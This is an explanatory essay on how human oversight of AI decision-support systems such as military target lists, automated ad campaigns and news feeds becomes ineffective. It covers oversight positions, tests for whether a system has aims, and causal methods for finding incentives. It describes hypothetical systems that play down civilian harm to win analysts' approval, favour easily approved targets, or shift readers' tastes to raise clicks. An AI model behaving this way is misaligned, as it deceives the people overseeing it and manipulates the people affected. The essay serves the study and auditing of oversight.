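# Loss of effective human oversight over AI decision-support systems that develop incentives of their own

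## Decision-support systems and what it means to oversee them

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person predictions, rankings or recommendations to use in making a decision. For example, a judge may read a computed risk of reoffending before ruling on parole, or an officer may choose from a computer-generated list of possible targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates the first such systems to the 1970s, when they ran mostly on elaborate decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced much of the manual work of building these systems, with software extracting patterns from large amounts of data that developers supply.

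Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish three functions of decision-support systems: describing a situation by filtering and flagging information, predicting what will happen (such as where enemy troops will move), and recommending an action. Some systems do only one of these and some do all three. An autonomous weapon, once activated, finds and attacks a target without further human input, whereas a decision-support system's output has no effect until someone acts on it.

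### One recommendation from start to finish

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on American military AI by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical but realistic case. Intelligence analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. The system combines intercepted messages between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles, and social media posts in which civilians mention unusual troop movements. It then ranks the targets and lists, for each one, a confidence level, the sources used and an estimate of the damage a strike would do nearby. When an analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, the system pairs available platforms with munitions.

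Then new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move. The analyst asks again, limiting the options to forces already in place. The munition they carry has a larger blast radius, so the system updates its damage estimate. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes, and the commander decides whether to authorise the recommended strike.

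People make real choices throughout that sequence, but they never see the candidates that ranked too low to appear, and they work from a summary of the intercepts and images unless they look for the originals. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Militaries already use software of this general kind, including the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender.

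The human still matters because, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, a civilian whom the system wrongly labels a combatant is harmed only if a person believes the label and acts on it. But people may believe it too easily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without checking independently. Omissions are harder to guard against than wrong entries. If the system fails to mark a school next to the target, nothing on the screen prompts anyone to ask about schools.

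### A campaign with a goal and a budget, and a news feed

In advertising, the human role has shrunk much further. In Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* (2025), Meta's chief executive said the company's ad system is heading toward one where a business states its objective, says how much it will pay for results and connects its bank account, and Meta delivers as many results as it can. Advertisers used to choose their own audience, such as women between 18 and 28 in one city, but Zuckerberg now describes such a choice as a "hint" to the system.

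Meta's Advantage+ already does much of this. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and raw material for the ads, and the system decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. The format leaves little room for manual control. Meta's developer guide, *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*, explains that a campaign loses its Advantage+ status if the advertiser excludes a placement (a spot where ads can appear) at campaign level. In August 2026, *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that brands would no longer be able to choose which apps carry their ads.

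This is no longer strictly decision support, since nobody approves the individual choices. The advertiser still decides whether to keep paying, but that decision also depends partly on the system, because measuring results is among the tasks that Zuckerberg says Meta has been automating.

A news feed supports smaller decisions and far more of them: what to read, answer or pass on. The social network X has published the code behind its For You feed, and PPC Land (2026), a trade outlet, dates the release to 20 January 2026. The documentation in xAI's *x algorithm* describes two pools of posts, one from accounts that the reader follows and one from the rest of the network. For each post, a model called Phoenix estimates how likely this reader is to engage with it. The feed then ranks all the posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities, which in its simplest form is

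score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one kind of response, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that the company gives to that response.

Changing the weights can reverse the order of the same two posts for the same reader. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If likes and replies count equally, A comes first, by 0.11 to 0.09. If a reply counts ten times as much as a like, B comes first, by 0.45 to 0.20.

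A system's objective is the quantity its makers train, tune or select it to increase. For the feed, it is roughly a weighted measure of engagement. For an ad campaign, it may be sales, app installations or the contact details of likely customers. For a target list, it could be agreement with analysts' past judgements, though armed forces seldom publish such details.

### Where the human stands

An overseer is the person or body whose job is to check a system's outputs and stop harmful ones. People usually describe the overseer as being in the loop, on the loop or over the loop. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find this metaphor too vague and instead ask a causal question: does the process need the human to produce an output, or does it run unless the human steps in?

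A human in the loop acts as a gate, because no output takes effect without her approval. She can stop any single output that she recognises as wrong, but she cannot stop the system from discarding a better option before she sees it. A pattern spread over thousands of approvals is also hard to notice when she reviews them one at a time. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning accountability in applications built on language models, cites repeated warnings that this kind of review becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough.

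A human on the loop can interrupt a process that otherwise runs by itself. Baum and Laux use an older scale of automation to show where this kind of oversight begins. At level 5, the computer acts only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to object and acts unless she does. Moving up one level reverses the effect of inattention, because a distracted operator blocks the action at level 5 and lets it through at level 6. She also can't interrupt a process that moves faster than she can react. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, mentions collision detection as a case where designers sensibly leave the human out altogether.

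Over the loop, people set rules beforehand and audit the results afterwards. Neither activity can change a particular decision as the system makes it; both work on the process that will produce later ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sums up the bargain: this position copes with large volumes and sees harm to individuals late. It has one advantage that the other two lack. A slow change in what a million readers click on is invisible to anyone who judges posts singly, and an audit can find it. (The delay itself is not decisive. Baum and Laux count a weekly batch review as live oversight if no output takes effect until the review is over.)

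One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a driver whose car asks her to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency before she could react. She can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance. People's positions also differ across the three domains. The commander with a target list acts as a gate. An advertiser using Advantage+ mostly sets rules and can shut it off. The reader of a feed is affected by it but does not oversee it. Any oversight of the ranking comes from the company's staff, who choose the weights and can audit the results, or from outsiders with enough access to check.

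*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends combining oversight positions according to the stakes and reserving individual approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people. It describes approval of every action as impossible from the start when an AI agent takes many actions over a long task.

### Formal approval and effective oversight

Effective oversight reliably prevents or corrects harmful outputs. Formal approval is a human sign-off that the procedure requires, whether or not it could have changed the outcome. An official who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, provides only formal approval, even if they hold the right position to oversee the system.

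European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory gate could satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, and expects overseers to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared human with a switch may protect people better than a careless one at a gate. By their definition, an overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene, so as to "substantially" reduce the risks, though they concede that it is hard to say how much reduction is enough.

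*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the gap between the two "fictional human oversight", where a reviewer is present but lacks the time, evidence, expertise or authority to reach an independent judgement. The paper treats this as a failure of the organisation more than of the reviewer, which seems right, since the organisation sets the workload and decides what happens to people who say no. It is harder to say how common the problem is because, as *LAAF* notes, independent evaluations of oversight mechanisms have mostly taken place under simulated conditions.

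People's formal responsibility for what an AI system does can grow even as their control over it shrinks. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* that, under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for the changes Meta's AI makes to their ads.

### The last word and the score

Overworked reviewers and careless sign-offs would be a problem even if the software only reported measurements, as a thermometer does. Decision-support systems are harder to oversee because, although the human makes the final decision, the system selects what the human sees, and its score may improve when it changes what the human believes or wants.

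A decision-support system has an incentive to produce any effect that would raise its score on its objective, whether or not anyone wants that effect. The incentive is a property of the scoring rule and does not imply that the system has a mind. For example, if a feed gives replies a high weight, it would score higher if its readers came to enjoy arguing, because they would reply more. The feed therefore has an incentive to make readers more argumentative, even if it never acts on it. Whether a given feed does act on it has to be tested by experiment.

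The same reasoning applies to the target list. If developers tune the system on analysts' approvals, it could raise its approval rate by proposing better targets or by proposing ones that are easier to approve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system might learn to favour low-value targets because analysts can confirm them quickly. They also worry that a system might play down expected civilian harm because that is what its operators hope to hear. As evidence, they point to experiments in which researchers observed these types of failure in advanced models, but they offer no case from a real operation.

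Such effects can compound in a retraining loop, where a system's outputs change people's behaviour and that behaviour becomes its next training data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human prevents accidents, in weapons policy she authorises force, and in machine learning she gives feedback that the model learns from. A single click on "approve" can now do all three jobs, so a reviewer who checks the system may also be training it on the outputs that get past her.

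Forecasts about people are unreliable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. People can also be changed by systems that make predictions about them. Unlike an artillery shell, whose course is not affected by a forecast of where it will land, a reader may well change after a year of posts that a model picked for her.

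Decision-support systems can shape the judgment of even the experts who oversee them. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in an intensive care unit. She can override every alert, but after long use of the system, its way of assessing risk has become part of her own. Even when she disagrees with the system, she relies partly on criteria she learned from it.

A bad outcome therefore has several possible causes, which can look identical from outside. Suppose a civilian appears near the top of a target list. This may be an error, meaning a wrong output that serves no objective, if the records are out of date and his phone number used to belong to a fighter. It may reflect the owner's aim, if the command lowered the threshold to get more targets. It may come from a learned incentive, meaning one that training created without anyone asking for it, if tuning on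 fast approvals favoured people with thin, easily confirmed files. Or the model may have a goal of its own, meaning an aim that it represents internally and pursues across different situations, which is a much stronger claim and takes separate tests to establish. Updating the records would fix only the first of these causes.

### Saying which system

Wood and colleagues argue that debates about risk go wrong when they treat "AI" as one thing, and that critics should name the type of system they mean. They survey military uses from target nomination to aircraft maintenance and office work, and find that a criticism of one often does not apply to another. Face recognition may misidentify people because of how they look. Software that transcribes intercepted radio traffic does not have that problem, but it may flag a harmless local idiom as suspect. A system that nominates targets lets people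 hand over a grave moral decision, while a search tool for Pentagon regulations raises few worries.

The advice is sound, though naming a system is not always enough. Wood and colleagues themselves say that context usually matters more than the system does, but they set it aside for reasons of length. The American Patriot missile system, an example from Blanchard and Bruun, shows why context matters. An operator decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, while the system engages the target by itself in "auto-fire" mode. The hardware is the same, but the operator is a gate in the first mode and at most a switch in the second. A claim about the risks of such a system has to include its name, its configuration, its objective and the position of the human.

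## How to tell a tool from a system with aims of its own

Decision-support systems are tools in the sense that they leave action to people, as maps do. Unlike maps, many ranking systems adjust to whatever their users respond to. Researchers have argued since 1960 about when a machine that adjusts in this way has an aim of its own, and in recent years they have proposed formal tests.

### Wiener's warning

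In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the mathematician who founded cybernetics, rejected the common view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main evidence was a program that played checkers. Programs of this kind score each possible move by a weighted sum of factors, including pieces gained and freedom to move, much as X's feed scores posts. This one also reviewed its past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of learning, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

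Wiener concluded that we need to be certain "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want. He was writing about machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that people lack the information to intervene in time. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

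The warning applies to decision support even though the commander can always refuse. Wiener thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough. He compared its operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his body. The factory owner could have stopped production on any day of those six months. Likewise, an officer may have full authority to reject a target but no information that would lead her to do so.

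### The case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) argued that even very capable AI could be fairly safe if it only gave advice. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity worried about AI far more intelligent than people. He complained that the institute ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. His model of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

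Karnofsky described the difference as two short programs. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent carries out the action. The tool's program has no instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect its summary to mislead anyone. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to his post, gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. A tool would show both to the user, who could reject the plan to kill everyone.

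Some critics told Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is already a kind of action. He answered that a tool takes its data set as fixed, but can report that more data would help and explain how to collect them.

The argument works for any program that fits this description, but many decision-support systems don't. A feed's data are not fixed, because readers react to what the feed showed them yesterday and their reactions become part of D. The summary may not be neutral either. If developers tune a target list on analysts' approvals, they are training the summary, as well as the calculation, to win approval, and the summary that wins the most approvals may not be the most informative.

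In a related reply, researchers at the institute argued that a program needs a model of the user and a measure of what counts as a good explanation to carry out even a simple-sounding instruction like "Summarise the plan for the user" well. A program scored on accuracy may favour predictions that come true because the user heard them, and one scored on how well things turn out may favour a useful falsehood. Some answers also have no short explanation, such as a chess move that rests on a search through billions of positions.

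This shows that advice can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as action. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, a defender of the institute would not flatly deny that tools are safer. That seems right, because a person who has to carry out a harmful plan at least has a chance to refuse.

### Why tools don't stay tools

Even if tools are safer, people may not keep them as tools. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a human check limits how much a faster machine can help. If people account for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the decision at most 1/h times as fast. However good its software gets, a trading firm whose staff account for half of that time can at most double its speed unless it removes the staff.

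Improvements in a tool can also reduce the human's role in decisions. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly help by preparing openings.

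Turning a tool into an agent takes little work. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals* explains that a good planner becomes an agent if someone tells it to keep coming up with actions that serve a goal and to carry them out. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described doing this routinely on a small scale. Once a script answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added that learning to do this without causing damage had taken long experience and many errors.

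Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to study and how long to compute will learn more efficiently than one that can't. He offers a short proof that an agent never performs worse than a tool, since it can always restrict itself to giving answers. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it covers performance but not safety. Gwern also accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, or stop it in some places. His argument gives good reason to expect pressure towards agency, which fits what has happened to advertisers' controls, but it doesn't show that agents will always replace tools.

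One of his examples is a problem for anyone who classifies systems by their interfaces. YouTube used to recommend videos by predicting which one a viewer would watch next. It later adopted reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the rewards that follow its actions. Viewers still chose from a list, but YouTube had changed how it trained the system that made the list.

Gwern also uses Karnofsky's own example to argue against him. So many drivers follow Google Maps and Waze that the two services change the traffic they forecast, and they can make it worse for everyone by sending each driver down the route that is best for that driver alone. This effect is real and weakens the claim that a map only informs, but it doesn't show that the software has an aim, since a fallen tree changes traffic too. Showing an aim would take further evidence, such as that the software would suggest different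 routes if its suggestions affected traffic differently.

### Device or agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat something as having goals when doing so helps us predict it. In this approach, which he called the intentional stance, we assume that the thing is a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. In the physical stance, we instead predict its behaviour from its makeup and the laws of physics. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if the room is too cold, switch on the heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple, and both let us predict what it does.

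Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it pursues. They then ask how probable the observed behaviour would be under a whole collection of device descriptions, and how probable it would be under a collection of agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

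P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

For example, if the agent descriptions gave the behaviour a probability of 0.009 and the device descriptions gave it 0.001, the chance that the system is an agent would be 90%.

Orseau and colleagues compared two explanations for how a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The first was that the triangle was a device, reacting only to its last move and whatever was in the cell ahead, which still allows more than 100 trillion different rules. The second was that it was an agent heading for one of the balloons, and that it might switch to another on the way. Some paths fitted the device explanation better, and others fitted the agent explanation better.

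The method requires only a record of behaviour, which is useful when a company won't open its system to inspection. However, the answer depends on which descriptions the observer includes and how likely she thinks each one is. Because the method uses only what the system has done, she can also mistake an accidental effect for an aim. For example, a rock that happens to block a pipe can be accurately described as minimising the flow of water, but if someone fitted a wider pipe, the rock would not adjust to block it.

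### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions from what it observes. The paper contrasts agents with a rock, which would behave the same whatever effects it had.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips and ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse's chances of reaching the cheese are

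going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So it should go right. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, the two results swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side 75% of the time. But if both things change at once, going right is best again, with the same 70% chance. An experimenter who changed both would see no change in the mouse's behavior and might wrongly conclude that it had no goal.

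The words "knows about the change" matter because a mouse can't respond to a change that lasts one round if it doesn't notice it, though over many rounds it can learn that the cheese has moved. Similarly, if an experiment on a feed ends before the next round of training, it may reveal nothing about what that training would do.

Kenton and colleagues also use experiments of this kind to tell ends from means. If the mouse's chance of getting cheese no longer depends on where it stands, it has no reason to adjust to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to reach the cheese.

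Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning and their training processes. A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change while it is in use, generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, but the training process that produced it would adapt.

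The two approaches can classify the same system differently. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network can play at a high level without searching ahead, and its moves are much easier to predict by assuming it wants to win than from a list of its weights, so the intentional stance suits it. But if the rules changed so that the winning player lost, the network, with its weights fixed, would presumably keep playing as before, and Kenton's test would then classify it as a device. For oversight, whether a system adapts is usually the more useful question, because overseers who block one harmful route to a high score need to know whether the system will find another.

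### A measure instead of a verdict

Kenton's procedure requires the modeller to label some variables as mechanisms, which are settings that govern how events unfold, such as how slippery the ice is. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that the definition doesn't determine which variables should get that label. They show that the same mouse counts as an agent only if the modeller includes the mechanisms. They also object that the procedure gives only a yes or no answer and is hard to run on a real system.

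The objection is fair, though Kenton and colleagues do give the label some practical meaning. A change to a mechanism lasts long enough for the system to adapt to it, while an ordinary event affects only one round. An assessor can therefore remove much of the ambiguity by stating in advance how long the change will last and which parts count as the system. Different choices will still produce different answers, as they do for the thermostat.

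MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random. They allow for every level of competence, so that a clumsy system can still count as pursuing a goal. At each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve that level of success, so as not to assume anything else about the system. The score uses whichever of these predictions fits best:

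goal-directedness = average of [log(probability that the best prediction gave to the action taken) − log(probability under random choice)]

Their version of the mouse example has no ice. The mouse sees the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. It would be 0 for a mouse that moves at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese.

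A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. The number measures how well the cheese explains the behaviour, so an assessor has to check separately whether the system is seeking or avoiding something.

Reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best way to cross a small grid to a goal while avoiding a cliff. The score was 37.8 when the goal was one square long, but fell to 18.9 when they extended it to four squares, because more ways of moving would have succeeded. Similarly, if readers would click on almost anything, a high click rate is weak evidence that a feed is built around getting clicks.

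The measure has several limits. It depends on what the assessor thinks to measure. If a feed steered its readers' politics but the assessor recorded only their shopping, the score could be misleadingly low. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation also counts as perfectly goal-directed towards its own outputs, so measuring a language model against its own text tells us very little. The calculation requires running different policies in the system's environment, which outsiders can seldom do with a commercial feed. The score also describes behaviour only under the conditions tested. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberate changes of the kind Kenton and colleagues use may help separate real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

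### One recommender, frozen and retrained

Suppose that a feed can show its readers calm posts or angry ones. At present, a month of angry posts makes people argumentative, and they reply more. Now suppose that people change, so that a month of angry posts makes them log off instead. (An assessor could make this change in a simulation, or look for a group of readers who already react that way.)

If the model is frozen, it will keep showing angry posts because it was trained when they drew replies. It fails the test of adaptation, as the thermostat did. If the company retrains the model on each week's responses, the new data will include the drop in replies, and later versions will show calmer posts. The model and its retraining loop together pass the test. An assessor who received only a copy of the model could correctly report that it doesn't adapt, but would miss the retraining loop that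 allows the whole system to adapt.

The assessor has to examine the whole loop, including the data the company collects, the score it trains on and how it chooses between versions. Even a company that never retrains a model may run several models side by side each month and keep the one with the most engagement. This selection is also a loop, and it can favour effects that nobody asked for.

Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed safeguard that can easily leave a feedback loop in place. It scores a feed on the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than on actual clicks, so that the feed gains nothing by changing users. An earlier analysis had judged this safe using an influence diagram, a type of causal map that the next section explains. But engineers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people started reacting differently to what they saw, the predictions would change,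 and so would the recommendations. The safeguard works only if the predictions come from a source that doesn't pass information about these changed reactions back to the feed.

A passing result is still ambiguous, because a feed that merely follows its readers' tastes will also show different posts once those tastes change. To tell following from steering, the assessor can compare how the feed treats newcomers with identical histories before and after the change. If newcomers now get calmer posts from the start because angry ones would later drive them away, the feed has adapted to its own effects on people. If they get the same posts as before, and the selection changes only as each person's clicks do, the feed is probably just following their tastes.

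Freezing is also a less conclusive test for language models than for the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. We can tell a language model the same thing in its instructions, and it may change its behaviour while its parameters stay the same. We therefore need to test whether it adapts during use, as well as across rounds of training.

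### Four explanations for a bad outcome

Suppose a feed's readers have grown angrier over a year, and an experiment has shown that the feed caused it. Any of the four explanations given earlier for the target list could also apply here, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | What it would mean here | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | A fault sends angry posts to people who asked for gardening tips | The mistakes lower the score about as often as they raise it, and they stop when someone fixes the fault |
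| Owner's aim | The company wants heated arguments and gives replies a high weight to get them | Settings, instructions or internal messages show that staff chose the effect, or knew about it and kept it |
| Learned incentive | Nobody asked for anger, but training found that it increased replies | The effect raises the score, grows over rounds of training, and fades when engineers retrain the model on a score that no longer rewards it |
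| Model's own goal | The trained model represents an aim internally and pursues it | Without retraining, the model finds new routes when someone blocks the old one, and keeps pursuing the aim in unfamiliar situations, even where this lowers its score |

It makes sense to look for plain error first, because correcting the data and running the system again takes little effort. But an error can turn into a learned incentive. For example, the outdated phone records that put a civilian on a target list also produce thin files. If reviewers happen to approve those files quickly, and developers then train the system on approvals, the system will learn to favour files like them, and correcting the records will no longer be enough.

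An experiment may not show whether a system's behavior comes from its owner's aim or from an incentive the system learned, because in both cases the behavior raises the score and responds to a change in it. The difference lies in what the staff wanted and knew, so the best evidence is usually in documents and testimony. The explanation can also change over time. If managers discover that their feed makes people angry and decide to leave it alone because revenue is up, the anger is the owner's aim from then on.

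The claim that the model itself has a goal needs the most evidence. The assessor needs to see the model pursue the same end by different means in situations unlike those it was trained on. A high goal-directedness score is not enough, because a frozen model can behave very purposefully just by repeating what training rewarded. Adaptation through the retraining loop is not enough either, because it is the training process that adapts. Evidence from inside the model would also help. MacDermott and colleagues expect that such evidence could be more reliable than behaviour when conditions change, although in 2024 they described the methods for getting it as still in their infancy. Their experiments used small grids on a laptop, so they show how one might measure a goal but are not evidence that any deployed feed or target list has one.

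### "Only the owners have incentives"

Many people will think it is confused to talk about a system's incentives, because only the machine's owners have interests. Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, took that view in *Science* in September 1960, four months after Wiener's article appeared there. Today in Science History reproduces a passage in which Samuel writes that a machine "does not possess a will" and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

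An incentive, in the sense used here, belongs to the scoring rule and doesn't require the system to have a will. Samuel is right that there is no need to suppose one, and that whatever a system learns follows, in a sense, from rules that someone wrote. But a rule can have many consequences that its author neither wanted nor knew about. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory specified maximum output, and the factory produced piles of bottles that went unsold. This result followed from his instruction, but he almost certainly didn't want it, since it ruined him.

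An owner's aim and a system's learned incentive also differ in how they can be found and removed. An investigator can uncover an owner's aim by interviewing managers and reading their messages, but managers can't describe an effect they have never noticed. New managers can abandon their predecessors' aims on their first day, while a learned incentive remains until someone changes the score or the training.

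The objection is strongest as a point about blame. "The algorithm did it" is a poor excuse, and talk of incentives shouldn't make it sound better. A company that picks the score, profits from the results and can switch the system off is responsible for what the system learns to do.

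## How to work out what a system gains by changing people or events

Whoever is to blame for it, a learned incentive starts with an effect that would raise the score. An assessor can find many such effects on paper, before anyone runs an experiment, in four steps:

1. Write down the objective as a quantity that someone could compute, such as clicks per reader or the share of suggested targets that analysts approve.
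2. Write down the period over which that quantity counts. If the company compares versions of the system over a longer period than the training code uses, write down the longer one too.
3. List everything the output can affect, including people's beliefs, habits and workload, who keeps using the system, and what data it will collect next.
4. For each item on the list, ask whether changing it would raise the score within the period. Every yes is an incentive.

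Suppose developers tune a system that lists targets, using analysts' approvals as the score. If they count approvals batch by batch, the system can gain only from how it picks and presents the files in that batch. If they compare versions after six months, it can also gain from how the first weeks affected the analyst's trust. A version that happened to start with easy, obviously correct targets might get more approvals later, when the files were weaker, because the analyst already trusted it. This hypothesis would need testing, but an assessor who recorded the scoring period as a single batch could easily miss it.

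The four steps identify gains, including harmless ones. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people welcome some changes to their own tastes. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may want to enjoy them. They argue that causal analysis can't separate a welcome change from manipulation, because the difference depends on which preferences the person wants to have. So it makes sense to list the gains first and judge them afterwards.

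### Two days of a news feed

A hypothetical feed shows a reader one item a day, either calm or sensational. Today she would click a calm item with probability 0.5 and a sensational one with probability 0.4. If she sees a sensational item today, her tastes change, and tomorrow she would click a sensational one with probability 0.8. Calm items don't change her tastes.

If the company counts clicks for one day, the best choice is the calm item, by 0.5 to 0.4. Over two days, the system has four possible plans:

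| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Calm | Sensational | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Sensational | Calm | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Sensational | Sensational | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

Now the best plan is to show sensational items on both days, which loses a tenth of a click today but gains three tenths tomorrow. The reader and what the company counts are the same in both cases, and only the period has changed.

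Suppose the engineers then credit the system, for tomorrow, only with the clicks she would have made if today's item had not changed her tastes. The total in the last row falls to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and the system returns to calm items.

The longer the scoring period, the weaker a lasting influence can be and still raise the feed's total score. Over two days, the sensational item is worth showing only if it raises tomorrow's probability above 0.6. Over 30 days, if the change in taste lasts, anything above about 0.503 is enough, because the item lowers the expected score on the first day and raises it on the other 29. A company that lengthens the scoring period to encourage long-term satisfaction may therefore also reward the feed for small, slow influences on its readers.

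### Influence diagrams

Real systems affect too many things for a table of plans. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are maps of what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for a part of its score, and a circle for anything else that matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the square marks information that the system has when it decides. The diagram for the two-day feed contains these two paths:

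today's item → today's click

today's item → tomorrow's tastes → tomorrow's click

The system has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if its influence on X, taken by itself, makes a difference to its score. To check this, take the best policy and compute its expected score. Then compute the score again with X set to the value that some other decision d would have given it, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, some d gives

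expected score with X as d would have made it ≠ expected score

In the two-day feed, the best policy shows the sensational item today, for an expected total of 1.2 clicks. If the reader saw that item, with its 0.4 expected clicks, but had the tastes she would have had after a calm one, the best item tomorrow would be calm and the expected total would be 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks. Because the two totals differ, the system has a control incentive on her tastes. If the company counts only today's click, her tastes tomorrow don't affect the score, so the system has no such incentive.

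A control incentive can exist even when the best policy doesn't act on it. Suppose the sensational item raised tomorrow's probability to only 0.55. The system would show calm items, since 1.0 is more than 0.4 + 0.55 = 0.95. Without today's loss, though, the changed tastes would raise the total to 0.5 + 0.55 = 1.05, so the system still has an incentive to change them. If someone later made sensational items more likely to be clicked when shown, the system's best choice could change even though nobody had changed its objective.

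The assessor often doesn't know any of these probabilities, but Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone gives part of the answer. A diagram permits a control incentive on X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. If there is no such chain, the incentive is impossible whatever the probabilities are. If there is one, some system with that diagram has the incentive, though the system being assessed may not.

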